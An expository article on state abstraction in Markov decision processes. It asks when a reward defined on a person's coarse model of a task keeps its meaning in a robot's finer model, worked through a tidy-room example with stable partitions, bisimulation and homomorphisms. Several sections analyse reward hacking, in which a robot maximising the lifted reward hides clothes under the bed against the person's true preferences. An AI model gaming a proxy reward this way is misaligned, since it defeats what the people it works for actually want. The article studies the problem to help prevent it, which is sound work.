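# State abstraction and the transfer of rewards from coarse to fine models

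## Coarse models, fine models and what "without loss" can mean

State abstraction, or state aggregation, means replacing a detailed model of a decision problem with a smaller one that treats many situations as one. Engineers do it to make planning and learning easier, and people do it all the time without noticing. Someone who asks a household robot for a tidy room perhaps has two conditions in mind, tidy and untidy, while the robot may distinguish millions of arrangements. The request amounts to a reward defined on those two conditions, but the robot has to choose among the many arrangements that count as tidy. Some of these, such as one with clothes piled under the bed, may not be what the person wanted.

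When does a reward written for the small model keep its meaning in the large one? De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) introduced the general form of this question. In it, an agent has a utility function over the states of one model, adopts a better model, and must find a way to apply the old function to the new states. Alignment researchers face the same question in the pointers problem, the difficulty of connecting what a person values to anything in a machine's model of the world.

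Most of the relevant mathematics was developed to shrink a large problem without spoiling its solution. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, traces it back to early work by Fox and by Whitt on approximating dynamic programs. In that literature, the reward is defined on the detailed states, and researchers average it to get a reward for the broad ones. Here, the reward is written for the broad states and then applied to the detailed ones. Much of the theory is still usable, but a theorem that takes the detailed reward as given can't show whether a reward written for broad states suits the detailed ones.

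### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R, a discount factor γ, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Rewards can attach to states, to actions taken in states, or to transitions between states, but rewards on states, R(s), are enough for now.

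A policy π gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises. Discounting reduces a stream of rewards to a single number so that policies can be compared. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t and adds up the results. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its original value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10.

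The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the present step and everything after it:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′), summing over all next states s′.

The Q-value does the same for a given first action a, with the agent following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

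A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Here is the person's model of the room, which will serve as the example throughout. It has two states: Tidy, with reward 1, and Untidy, with reward 0. The discount factor is 0.9. A tidy room stays tidy from one step to the next with probability 0.9, whatever the robot does, and otherwise becomes untidy. In an untidy room the robot can put things away, which succeeds half the time, or hide them, which always succeeds. (A person might not list hiding among the options, but suppose that the robot has both and the person's model covers both.)

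If the robot always hides, the two Bellman equations are

V̄(Tidy) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V̄(Tidy) + 0.1 × V̄(Untidy)]

V̄(Untidy) = 0 + 0.9 × V̄(Tidy).

The bar marks quantities in the person's model. Substituting the second equation into the first gives V̄(Tidy) = 1 / 0.109, or about 9.17, and so V̄(Untidy) is about 8.26. If the robot always puts things away, the second equation changes to

V̄(Untidy) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V̄(Tidy) + 0.5 × V̄(Untidy)],

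and the solutions are about 8.59 for Tidy and 7.03 for Untidy. The Q-value of putting things away once and hiding them ever after is 7.84, also short of 8.26. In this model hiding is the optimal plan, for the plain reason that it gets to Tidy faster and Tidy is all the model contains.

### The state map and the lifted reward

The robot's model splits Tidy into two states: Put away, where everything is in its place, and Hidden, where everything is under the bed. Untidy stays the same. The robot's model is the fine model and the person's is the coarse model (the ground MDP and the abstract MDP in the literature). A state map φ sends each fine state to the coarse state it counts as. Here φ sends Put away and Hidden to Tidy, and Untidy to Untidy. All the fine states that φ sends to the same coarse state form a block, so the example has one block of two states and one block of one. Every fine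 state belongs to exactly one block.

A person who draws the blocks of a state map is deciding which changes count. Abel illustrates this with a hiker on the way back to camp, who needs only a handful of states: some stretches of forest, the bridge and the camp. The coarse state changes when the hiker arrives at the bridge, but not when clouds move or birds fly past. In the tidy room, moving the clothes from the wardrobe to the space under the bed doesn't change the coarse state.

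The lifted reward, R̄∘φ, gives each fine state s the reward R̄(φ(s)), which is the reward the person assigned to φ(s), the coarse state that s maps to. Put away and Hidden each get 1, and Untidy gets 0.

Lifting a reward through φ always yields a function on the fine states. De Blanc likewise observes that composing a utility function on the old states with a map from new states to old ones gives a utility function on the new states. Because φ doesn't have to meet any condition, a lifted reward can be well defined and still encourage the wrong behavior. For example, if φ sends the fine state Untidy to the coarse state Tidy, and both tidy fine states to the coarse state Untidy, the robot is rewarded for leaving the clothes on the floor. We therefore need to ask which guarantees a lifted reward has, and under what conditions.

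The coarse model's transition probabilities are usually computed by averaging over the fine model. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the coarse rewards and transitions as weighted sums over the fine states in a block, with weights that add up to 1 within each block. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) notes that the weights don't affect the coarse reward when all the states in a block have the same reward. This is always the case under a lifted reward, but the weights can still affect the coarse transitions considerably.

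### Three guarantees

"The reward carries over without loss" can mean at least three things, and one can be true when another is false. Two of them compare the coarse model with the fine model, without considering the person's deeper wishes. The third ignores the coarse transitions and compares two rewards inside the fine model.

Value preservation holds when the coarse model predicts correctly how much lifted reward each fine state will yield. To use a coarse policy π̄ in the fine model, the robot looks up φ(s) and does what π̄ prescribes there. Value preservation then demands, for every coarse policy π̄, every fine state s and every first action a,

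Q^(π̄∘φ)(s, a) = Q̄^π̄(φ(s), a),

with the fine transitions and the lifted reward on the left and the coarse model on the right. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) sets up a comparison of this kind: it extends the value function of a coarse policy to the fine states and bounds the distance to the value function of a fine policy. Value preservation is the case where the distance is zero.

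Plan preservation is a weaker requirement. It holds when a plan that is optimal in the coarse model is also optimal for the lifted reward among all policies in the fine model, including those that treat two states of the same block differently. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) writes this plan as π*(φ(s)), where φ maps the fine state s to its block and π* is the optimal policy in the coarse model.

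Value preservation implies plan preservation. If the coarse model gets every Q-value right, then no first action in any fine state beats the action that the coarse plan prescribes, because none does in the coarse model. A policy that no single change of action can improve is optimal, so the coarse plan is optimal in the fine model. The converse is false because a coarse model can produce the right plan from a wrong forecast. Case B below shows how wrong the forecast can be before the plan is wrong too.

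Ranking preservation concerns what the person really wants. Suppose there is a true fine reward, the one the person would give to the fine states if they could tell them apart. This assumption may fail, since someone who has never thought about the space under the bed may have no settled opinion on it. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π from the start. Ranking preservation holds when J orders all fine policies the same way under the lifted reward as under the true fine reward, including ties.

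The vocabulary is not standard, and the term "value preserving" can be confusing. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) use it for abstractions that can still represent near-optimal policies. This doesn't guarantee that the coarse model's predictions are right, or even that planning in the coarse model would find those policies.

### Case A: accurate forecasts, wrong reward

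In Case A both tidy fine states last from step to step with probability 0.9, exactly as the person's model has it. For a robot that always hides, the fine Bellman equations under the lifted reward are

V(Hidden) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(Hidden) + 0.1 × V(Untidy)]

V(Untidy) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Hidden).

These are the coarse equations with Hidden in place of Tidy, so the answers are again 9.17 and 8.26. Replacing Tidy with Put away in the other pair gives 8.59 and 7.03. The coarse model predicts every number correctly. Hiding is optimal both in the coarse model and for the lifted reward in the fine one. This works because the two states in the Tidy block have the same probability as each other of moving to any given block. A grouping with this property is a stable partition. According to *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), exact equivalences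 of this family guarantee that aggregation preserves the value functions and the optimal policy.

Now suppose that the person, on finding the clothes under the bed, would put the worth of such a room at −3 a step. The first equation becomes

V(Hidden) = −3 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(Hidden) + 0.1 × V(Untidy)],

which gives about −27.5 for Hidden and −24.8 for Untidy. Putting things away never leads to Hidden, so its true worth is still 7.03. The lifted reward orders the two policies 8.26 to 7.03 in favour of hiding, and the true reward orders them 7.03 to −24.8 against it. The robot that maximises the lifted reward costs the person almost 32 units, on a scale where a room that is properly tidy for ever is worth 10.

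This problem comes from the choice of blocks, which put together two states that the person, if asked, would have kept apart. The coarse model's forecasts are flawless. Someone who checked up on the robot by counting the steps on which the room looked tidy would find that the count matched the model's forecast exactly.

A milder dislike of hidden mess than −3 would have caused the same problem. If Hidden is truly worth r a step, always hiding is worth about 8.26 × r from an untidy room, which exceeds 7.03 only when r is above roughly 0.85. The robot therefore has the wrong priorities even for a person who values hidden mess at 0.8 and real order at 1.

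Even the slack between 0.85 and 1 exists because the robot has so few choices. Suppose it has a third action, leaving the mess on the floor, which is worth 0 under either reward, and suppose r is 0.9. Consider a robot that chooses at random, once at the start, either to hide the mess for ever (with probability 0.9) or to leave everything where it is. Its expected lifted reward is 7.43, more than the 7.03 for putting things away, but its expected true reward is only 6.69. Preserving the ranking means preserving it across all available policies, and mixed policies like this one can reveal small differences between two rewards that a comparison of the obvious plans would miss.

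Two rewards can look quite different and still rank all policies the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards rank policies the same way if and only if some combination of three operations turns the first reward into the second.

- Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each move from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting state alone, so no policy gains on another.
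- Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.
- Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.

Shaping can change every entry of a reward without changing how it ranks policies, so comparing the lifted and true rewards state by state does not show whether they are equivalent. A valid test also needs the fine transition probabilities, because an action's expected reward depends on them. Two rewards can therefore rank all policies the same way in one room and differently in another.

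A lifted reward can fail to distinguish between some outcomes without reversing the order of any. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean any selection of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot's reward is 1 for each. Cleaning only the attic then gets the same reward as cleaning only the kitchen, though the owner prefers the kitchen. Still, the true and robot rewards never rank two selections in opposite orders. If the kitchen's true worth is 3 instead, the robot's reward is higher for the attic and bedroom together (2 against 1), while the owner would rather have the kitchen alone (3 against 2.5). Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable when some change of policy raises the expected return of one and lowers that of the other. Case A is such a pair, but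 the cleaning example with a kitchen worth 2 is not, even though its reward fails strict ranking preservation because of the ties.

### Case B: right reward, wrong forecasts

In Case B the person doesn't mind things under the bed. Hidden is truly worth 1 a step, so the lifted reward and the true fine reward are the same function, and the ranking holds trivially. The problem is that clothes pushed under a bed tend to come out again. Hidden mess now stays out of sight with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, but the coarse model still uses 0.9 for all of Tidy.

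From an untidy room, always hiding things now yields 6.21, not the predicted 8.26. Always putting things away yields 7.03, as predicted. Putting things away is therefore the better policy in the fine model, but the coarse plan is to hide them. Value preservation and plan preservation both fail.

| Policy, from Untidy | Coarse forecast | Case A, lifted reward | Case A, true reward | Case B, lifted and true reward |
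|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 8.26 | 8.26 | −24.8 | 6.21 |
| Always put away | 7.03 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 7.03 |

A plan can still be the better choice when its forecast is wrong. If hidden mess stayed out of sight with probability 0.8, hiding would yield 7.63, which is well below the forecast but above 7.03. Hiding remains the better choice until that probability drops to about 0.69.

Replacing the coarse model's 0.9 chance of staying tidy with a better estimate doesn't change the plan. Weighting the two tidy states equally lowers that chance to 0.7. The model then predicts 7.09 for hiding and 5.49 for putting things away, so the plan is still to hide. Any other weights give the same plan. As long as Tidy is one state, both actions lead to it, hiding with certainty and putting things away half the time. The actions also differ in how long the result lasts, but the coarse model cannot represent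 that difference.

The probability that a tidy-looking room stays that way for another step has no single correct value. It is 0.5 if the robot always hides things and 0.9 if it always puts them away. It can also change with time. If a tidy-looking room is equally likely to be either kind, it stays that way for one more step with probability 0.70. If it does, it lasts the next step with probability 0.76, because a room that has stayed tidy is more likely to be one where things were really put away. The room's history therefore helps predict its future even when its current appearance is known, which the Markov property rules out. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general case, in which the process that an abstraction induces may depend on the time step and the agent's policy, and need not be Markov.

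Case B also shows why "value preserving" in the sense of Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues is a different property. They measure the value loss of an abstraction as the gap between the best fine policy and the best policy expressible in coarse states. In Case B the gap is zero, because the coarse policy "When the room is untidy, put things away" is as good as any fine policy. But someone who plans in the coarse model will reject that policy and end up 0.82 worse off.

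### Which guarantee matters depends on who plans

If the robot receives only the reward, lifts it, and plans in its own fine model, Case B is harmless. The robot works out that hidden mess comes back, so it puts things away. This may surprise the person, who expected the clothes to go under the bed, but they get the better result. In Case A the same arrangement fails badly, and a more accurate fine model would only make the robot hide things more reliably.

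If the person instead plans in the coarse model and hands over the plan, both cases go wrong, because the plan in both is to hide. We then need plan preservation to know that the plan is best for the lifted reward, and ranking preservation to know that the best plan for the lifted reward is truly best, and together these are sufficient.

If a robot with a fine model always finds the optimal policy, the lifted reward needs to preserve only the optimal policies, not the full ranking. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formally separates these two relations, "same optimal policies" and "same ordering of policies" in a given environment, and notes that the second implies the first. The room example shows that the first doesn't imply the second. If its two problems are combined, hidden mess lasts with probability 0.5 and is truly worth −3 a step. The robot can also leave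 the mess on the floor, which is worth 0. Under the lifted reward, putting away comes first with 7.03, hiding second with 6.21 and leaving the mess last. Under the true reward, putting away is still first with 7.03, but leaving the mess is second and hiding is last, at −18.6. A robot that optimises the lifted reward perfectly therefore does what the person wants, but one that has not yet learned to put things away, or is bad at it, will hide the clothes when leaving them on the floor would have been better.

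Skalse, Howe and colleagues compare all pairs of policies for a similar reason. A learning algorithm can't be relied on to reach the optimum, so it matters what happens to the true reward along the way. The weaker property is also hard to tell from the stronger one by observing behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different rewards may have exactly the same optimal policy, in which case optimal behaviour cannot show which reward produced it. An owner could watch the competent robot put clothes in the wardrobe for years and have no evidence that its reward for hiding them is off by 4 per step.

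## Exact conditions: stable partitions and homomorphisms

The coarse model's forecasts were right in Case A, where the two kinds of tidy room last equally long, and wrong in Case B, where they don't. The general condition behind this difference is the stable partition. Write P(y | s, a) for the total probability that action a leads from the fine state s into block y, which is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all the states s′ in y. A partition is stable if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy

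P(y | s, a) = P(y | t, a) for every action a and every block y.

The transition probabilities from s and t need to match only for blocks, not for individual states. The clothes may end up in the wardrobe from s and in a chest of drawers from t, and the partition can still be stable if both results count as tidy and are equally likely.

### Lumpability, bisimulation and homomorphism

The condition has several names because people reached it from different problems. Kemeny and Snell (1960) studied it for Markov chains, which have states and transition probabilities but no actions or rewards, and called a chain lumpable if it meets the condition for a given partition. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. If the partition is stable and the policy treats the states in each block alike, that chain is lumpable. Kemeny and Snell also described weak lumpability, in which the blocks behave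 like a Markov chain for some starting distributions but perhaps not for others. Weak lumpability is little help to a robot that can't choose the state its environment starts in.

In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) extended the idea to decision problems by requiring equal block probabilities for each action separately. They called such a partition homogeneous, which means the same as stable.

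Bisimulation adds a condition on rewards. It is a relation between the states of two MDPs with the same actions, and every state of either MDP must be related to at least one state of the other. For each action, related states must have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving into related groups of states. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) takes this definition from Givan, Dean and Greig (2003). When the two MDPs are the same, the relation groups the states into a stable partition with uniform rewards.

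Because bisimulation is a relation rather than a function, it can connect two models when neither is a coarser version of the other. Suppose the person notices whether a tidy room smells of lavender, which the robot can't detect, while the robot knows which drawer each sock is in. No state map leads from the robot's model to the person's, but the two models may still be bisimilar if neither the smell nor the drawer affects anything else. Ravindran proves that two MDPs are bisimilar exactly when both can be mapped onto some third MDP without loss. In this example, the third model would contain only the states Tidy and Untidy.

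A map of that kind is an MDP homomorphism. In its general form it has two parts: a function f that sends each fine state to a coarse state, and, for each fine state s, a function g_s that sends the actions available in s to coarse actions. Every coarse state and every coarse action must be the image of something. The conditions are

P̄(y | f(s), g_s(a)) = P(y | s, a) for every coarse state y,

R̄(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

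If every g_s leaves the actions unchanged, f is a state map φ with a stable partition and matching rewards. Ravindran and Barto added the freedom to rename actions from state to state. *SMDP Homomorphisms* illustrates this with a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. If A and B are mirror-image squares, going east from A is equivalent to going north from B, since both moves end one step closer to the goal, in squares that are again mirror images. A homomorphism can therefore merge A and B. Without renaming actions, no two squares of this grid can merge, so Dean and Givan's method cannot make the model any smaller.

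People usually need this freedom when they describe what they want done, because they name actions by their purpose. "Put the clothes away" means turning left in a room with the wardrobe on the left and turning right in a room with the opposite layout.

When the reward is given on the fine states, a grouping can fail the reward condition. A reward lifted from the coarse model is uniform on every block, so it always satisfies this condition and only the transition condition needs checking. This makes the mathematics easier, but it also means that the definition no longer compares the coarse reward with anything else.

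### Why stable partitions preserve value

Suppose that the partition is stable and that P̄(y | x, a) is the probability that all the states in block x share. Fix a coarse policy π̄. The Bellman update turns a guess about the values into a better one by adding the present reward to the discounted average of the guesses for the next states. For a guess v about the coarse states, the coarse update is

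(T̄v)(x) = R̄(x) + γ Σ P̄(y | x, π̄(x)) v(y), summing over all blocks y.

The fine update T does the same for a guess V about the fine states, using the lifted reward and the lifted policy:

(TV)(s) = R̄(φ(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π̄(φ(s))) V(s′), summing over all fine states s′.

Now lift the coarse guess first, so that every fine state s starts with v(φ(s)), and then apply the fine update. All the next states in one block y have the same guess v(y), so we can add up their probabilities. Writing a for π̄(φ(s)), this gives

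(T(v∘φ))(s) = R̄(φ(s)) + γ Σ P(y | s, a) v(y)
= R̄(φ(s)) + γ Σ P̄(y | φ(s), a) v(y)
= (T̄v)(φ(s)).

The middle step is the only one that uses stability. Lifting and then updating gives the same result as updating and then lifting.

For example, suppose the guess in the tidy room is 10 for Tidy and 0 for Untidy, and the robot always hides things. The coarse update gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 for Tidy and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for Untidy. In Case A, the fine update of the lifted guess matches this, with 9.1 for Put away, 9.1 for Hidden and 9 for Untidy. In Case B, it gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 for Hidden instead of 9.1, so the order of lifting and updating matters.

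The coarse update leaves the true coarse values V̄ unchanged, by the Bellman equation. By the identity above, the fine update then leaves the lifted values V̄∘φ unchanged. Only one function can have this property, because two functions that differ by at most d anywhere differ by at most γd after an update. If both were unchanged, their largest difference would be at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. Hence V̄∘φ is the fine value function of the lifted policy. One more update with a free choice of first action gives the Q-values, which proves value preservation.

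Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result in this form for every coarse policy and for both finite and infinite state spaces. With finitely many actions, it also holds for the optimal values, because the argument still works after taking the maximum over actions. Ravindran proves the result for optimal values by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the best total is the reward, which matches by assumption. If the best totals match with m steps left, they also match with m + 1 left, because each next block has the same probability in both models and, by the induction hypothesis, the same best total. Letting m go to infinity gives the result for optimal discounted values.

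The theorem assumes that the person has the correct coarse model. Stability guarantees only that such a model exists on these blocks. If the person in Case A believed that tidy rooms stay tidy with probability 0.99, the partition would still be stable, but the forecasts would be wrong. Stability does make the probabilities easier to get right, because every fine state in a block has the same probability of moving to each block, so any within-block weights give the same average.

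### Lifting a policy when actions share a name

With a plain state map, the robot can directly take the action that a coarse policy selects, but with a homomorphism, that action is coarse and may correspond to several fine actions. Ravindran divides the coarse action's probability equally among them. If the coarse policy takes a′ with probability π̄(a′ | f(s)), and n fine actions in state s correspond to a′, each has probability π̄(a′ | f(s)) / n.

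In his worked example, one coarse state has two actions, which the policy takes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The corresponding fine state has the same two actions with their names swapped, so the lifted policy takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Another coarse state has a single action. One of the fine states that maps to it has two actions that both map to this action, and the lifted policy takes each with probability 0.5.

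Ravindran divides a coarse action's probability equally among its fine actions only to make the lifted policy unique. Any other division with the same total also works, because fine actions that map to the same coarse action have the same reward and the same chance of reaching each block. He then shows that an optimal coarse policy lifts to an optimal fine policy, a property called plan preservation. This needs a separate argument because two models can have equal optimal values but unrelated optimal policies.

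How the robot divides its choices between merged actions matters a great deal if the person cares about more than the coarse reward. If Case A is changed so that putting things away always succeeds, as hiding them does, both actions lead from an untidy room to Tidy with certainty, and a homomorphism can merge them into one coarse action, "clear the floor". The lifted value of clearing the floor from an untidy room is 8.26 however the robot divides its choices, so every division is an optimal lift of the same optimal plan. But when hidden mess is truly worth −3 a step, the true value is 8.26 if the robot always puts things away, −24.8 if it always hides them, and −8.26 if it follows Ravindran's rule and picks one of the two at random each time.

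### Why nothing weaker works for every reward

Stability is sufficient for value preservation, and it is also necessary if the forecasts must be right for every reward defined on the blocks. The proof below is derived here from the Bellman equation rather than taken from the literature.

Suppose that for every coarse reward and every coarse policy, all the states in a block have the same value. Value preservation requires at least this much, since the coarse model has only one number for each block. Take two states s and t in a block x, an action a, and a coarse policy that takes a in x. Let v(y) be the value that the states in block y share. Since s and t have the same reward, subtracting their Bellman equations leaves

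0 = V(s) − V(t) = γ Σ [P(y | s, a) − P(y | t, a)] v(y), summing over all blocks y.

For a single reward, this doesn't prove much, because the differences in brackets could be large and still cancel. They can't cancel for every v, so it remains to show that v can be anything.

Keep the policy fixed and let the reward vary. The values depend linearly on the reward. Two different rewards can't produce the same values, because the Bellman equation lets us work backwards from values to reward: R(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with a the action that the policy takes in s. If there are k blocks, a coarse reward is a list of k numbers and so is v. A linear map from lists of k numbers to lists of k numbers that never sends two lists to the same place must reach every list. Some reward therefore makes v equal to 1 on one chosen block y and 0 on all the others. For that reward the equation above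 becomes

γ [P(y | s, a) − P(y | t, a)] = 0.

With γ above zero, the two probabilities are equal. Since s, t, a and y were arbitrary, the partition is stable.

In Case B the blocks fail this test. If the robot always hides things, a room where the clothes are put away at the start has a value of 8.20, and a room where they are under the bed has a value of 6.90. Both rooms start in the Tidy block with the same reward, so no single value for Tidy could be right for both.

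The claim needs the words "every reward" because a reward of 1 in every state has a value of 10 everywhere, and any partition forecasts it correctly. More generally, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two states can have equal values because different immediate rewards and different futures happen to cancel. They also prove the closest published result to the converse, that the map from states to groups is a homomorphism if and only if the grouping is a bisimulation. Their result establishes when a coarse model with matching one-step behaviour exists, whereas the derivation above uses forecasts for a whole family of rewards to deduce one-step behaviour.

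Requiring the condition to hold for all rewards is appropriate if someone has to choose the blocks before the reward is settled, or expects to revise the reward later without rebuilding the model. Otherwise it may seem excessive, since a person usually has one reward in mind.

### Finding the coarsest stable refinement

If the person's blocks aren't stable, we can split them until they are. Dean and Givan give an algorithm that does this for any starting partition, adapted from older methods for shrinking automata. In their setting, grouping the states by reward is a natural starting point, but here we start from the person's blocks.

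1. Begin with the person's blocks.
2. Choose a block x, an action a and a target block y, and compute P(y | s, a) for every fine state s in x.
3. If the results differ, split x so that states with equal results stay together.
4. Repeat until no choice of block, action and target leads to a split. Blocks that passed earlier need another check after any split, because the list of targets has changed.
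5. Give each final block the reward of the person's block that it came from, and the transition probabilities that its states share.

In Case A the algorithm stops at once because the person's two blocks are already stable. Whatever the robot does, Put away and Hidden both lead to Tidy with probability 0.9 and to Untidy with probability 0.1, and Untidy contains only one state.

In Case B, Put away leads to Tidy with probability 0.9 and Hidden leads to Tidy with probability 0.5, so Tidy splits into Put away and Hidden. The resulting partition has three blocks of one state each, which is the fine model itself. The person's reward now gives 1 to Put away, 1 to Hidden and 0 to Untidy, and the model correctly forecasts 6.21 for hiding and 7.03 for putting things away.

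A three-state example allows little between the coarse model and the fine one, so a slightly larger example shows better how the splits spread. Suppose clothes can be in the wardrobe, in a chest or under the bed. All three states count as tidy, but each of the first two persists with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.5. There are also two untidy states, one with the furniture unlocked and one with it locked, and a tidy room that becomes untidy is equally likely to enter either. In both untidy states, putting things away clears the floor half the time and otherwise changes nothing. When it succeeds, the clothes land in the wardrobe or the chest with equal probability if the furniture is unlocked, and the robot shoves them under the bed if it is locked. Hiding the clothes always puts them under the bed.

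| Round | Blocks at the start | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {wardrobe, chest, bed}, {unlocked, locked} | Chance of staying tidy: 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | The bed splits off |
| 2 | {wardrobe, chest}, {bed}, {unlocked, locked} | Chance that "put away" leads to the bed: 0 if unlocked, 0.5 if locked | The untidy block splits |
| 3 | {wardrobe, chest}, {bed}, {unlocked}, {locked} | All chances agree within every block | Stop |

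The two untidy states stay together in the first round because both lead to Tidy with the same probabilities under each action. They separate only after the bed becomes its own block. The wardrobe and the chest never separate. The final model has four blocks for five fine states, and the person's reward still takes only two values on them. The person doesn't care about locks but needs to know about them to forecast correctly.

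This algorithm finds the coarsest stable refinement of the person's blocks. Let s and t be any two states that some stable refinement keeps together. They have equal probabilities of reaching each of its blocks, and so of reaching any union of them. Every block in the algorithm starts as such a union, so the first split cannot separate s from t. The blocks are therefore still unions after the split, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. It follows that every stable refinement is at least as fine as the one the algorithm finds.

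The result is the coarsest refinement of the person's picture of the world that gives correct forecasts for every reward defined on its own blocks. It may be finer than necessary for the reward the person actually wrote. Suppose two untidy rooms differ only in what the robot does with the clothes. In one, it puts them into a box that springs open a step later with probability 0.5. In the other, it picks at random between a box that is sure to open and a box that is sure to hold. A closed box counts as tidy. From either room, the person would see the same sequences of tidy and untidy rooms with the same probabilities. The algorithm still separates the boxes, because they differ in their chances of opening, and then separates the rooms, because they lead to different boxes. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) study the difference between matching observations and bisimulation in *Equivalence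 Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They call states trace equivalent if, for any given sequence of actions, they produce the same probabilities of observation sequences, and they find that the relation between trace equivalence and bisimulation depends on how much the agent can observe.

To let an action in one state match a differently named action in another, Ravindran runs the same algorithm on state-action pairs. His example has four states and two actions. In s2, action a1 leads to s1 with probability 0.2 and to s4 with probability 0.8, and a2 swaps these probabilities. In s3, the two actions trade both their transition probabilities and their rewards. Grouping the eight pairs by reward gives three groups. Two pass the check, and the third needs one split because its pairs with s1 always lead to s2 or s3, while its pairs with s4 stay in s4. The result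 merges s2 and s3, leaving three states, whereas a method that can't rename actions would have kept all four.

### How often the exact conditions hold

The algorithm is efficient relative to the size of the model, with a running time that Ravindran gives as linear in the number of state–action pairs and quadratic in the number of final blocks. It is still impractical if it requires listing every arrangement of a bedroom, so Dean and Givan designed their version to work on compact descriptions without listing all the states. Exact equivalence is also easier to compute with than approximate equivalence. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) gives a polynomial-time test for whether two MDPs are equivalent, but shows that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard.

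If the state consists of separate variables, such as the position of the clothes and the colour of the walls, there is a simpler method. Ravindran and Barto start with the variables that the reward depends on, add every variable that influences one of those at the next step, and repeat until there are no more to add. Dropping the remaining variables gives a homomorphism. A person who cares only whether the floor is clear would have to include where the clothes are and whether the wardrobe locks, but could leave out the colour of the walls. This method is quick but can miss reductions that involve more than dropping whole variables, such as those based on the symmetry of the grid.

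The bigger difficulty is that a useful exact coarse model may not exist. Ravindran and Barto call the homomorphism conditions very strict and say that they often lead to trivial results, meaning a coarse model that is no smaller than the fine one. In one of their test problems, an agent has to collect an object from each of five similar rooms and then reach a corridor. The problem as a whole has no useful homomorphism, but each room does, and a single small model of "get the object and leave the room" works for all five. For someone instructing a robot, this suggests that a coarse description is more likely to be exact for a limited errand than for everything the robot will do.

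Some learning systems use these conditions as training objectives. Instead of running a refinement algorithm, designers may train a network to compress each state into a short code from which it can predict the reward and the next code. Zhang and colleagues show that a code which meets both conditions exactly is a homomorphism, so it groups the states by a bisimulation even though nobody computed one. In Case A, a network trained on the person's lifted reward could meet both conditions exactly with a code that leaves out what is under the bed.

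### The true fine reward

None of these results guarantees ranking preservation. The true fine reward doesn't appear in the definitions, the proofs or the algorithm as applied to a lifted reward, so the conclusions stay the same if the person's true reward for hidden mess changes from 1 to −3. In Case A the algorithm certifies the person's blocks as stable, and the robot that relies on the certificate goes on hiding the clothes. The standard theory starts from the fine reward, which would have revealed the problem. With −3 for Hidden and 1 for Put away, the reward condition fails, and grouping by reward puts the two states in different blocks before the refinement begins. But this requires someone to supply those numbers, which a person who thinks only in terms of Tidy and Untidy hasn't done.

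The same gap appears when we transfer properties other than value between the models. Zhang and colleagues use coalgebras, a general mathematical language for systems that change one step at a time, to show that a homomorphism transfers a wide class of such properties, including safety guarantees. If a guarantee on the fine states holds now and is sure to hold at the next step, their construction turns it into a valid guarantee on the coarse states. A coarse state counts as having the property if at least one of its fine states does. In Case A, with a robot that always puts things away, the property "nothing is under the bed" qualifies because it stays true once it is true. Tidy and Untidy both have this property, since each contains a fine state with nothing under the bed. The transferred guarantee is valid, but it no longer distinguishes a room with clothes under the bed from one without.

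In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) connects exactness to what an observer can find out. The setting is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. Nixon fixes a family of controllers with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and merges two observation histories if no controller in the family could tell them apart by what it would observe next. This gives a unique smallest model for each family. A family with fewer controllers gives a model at least as coarse, and removing the limits recovers the bisimulation grouping.

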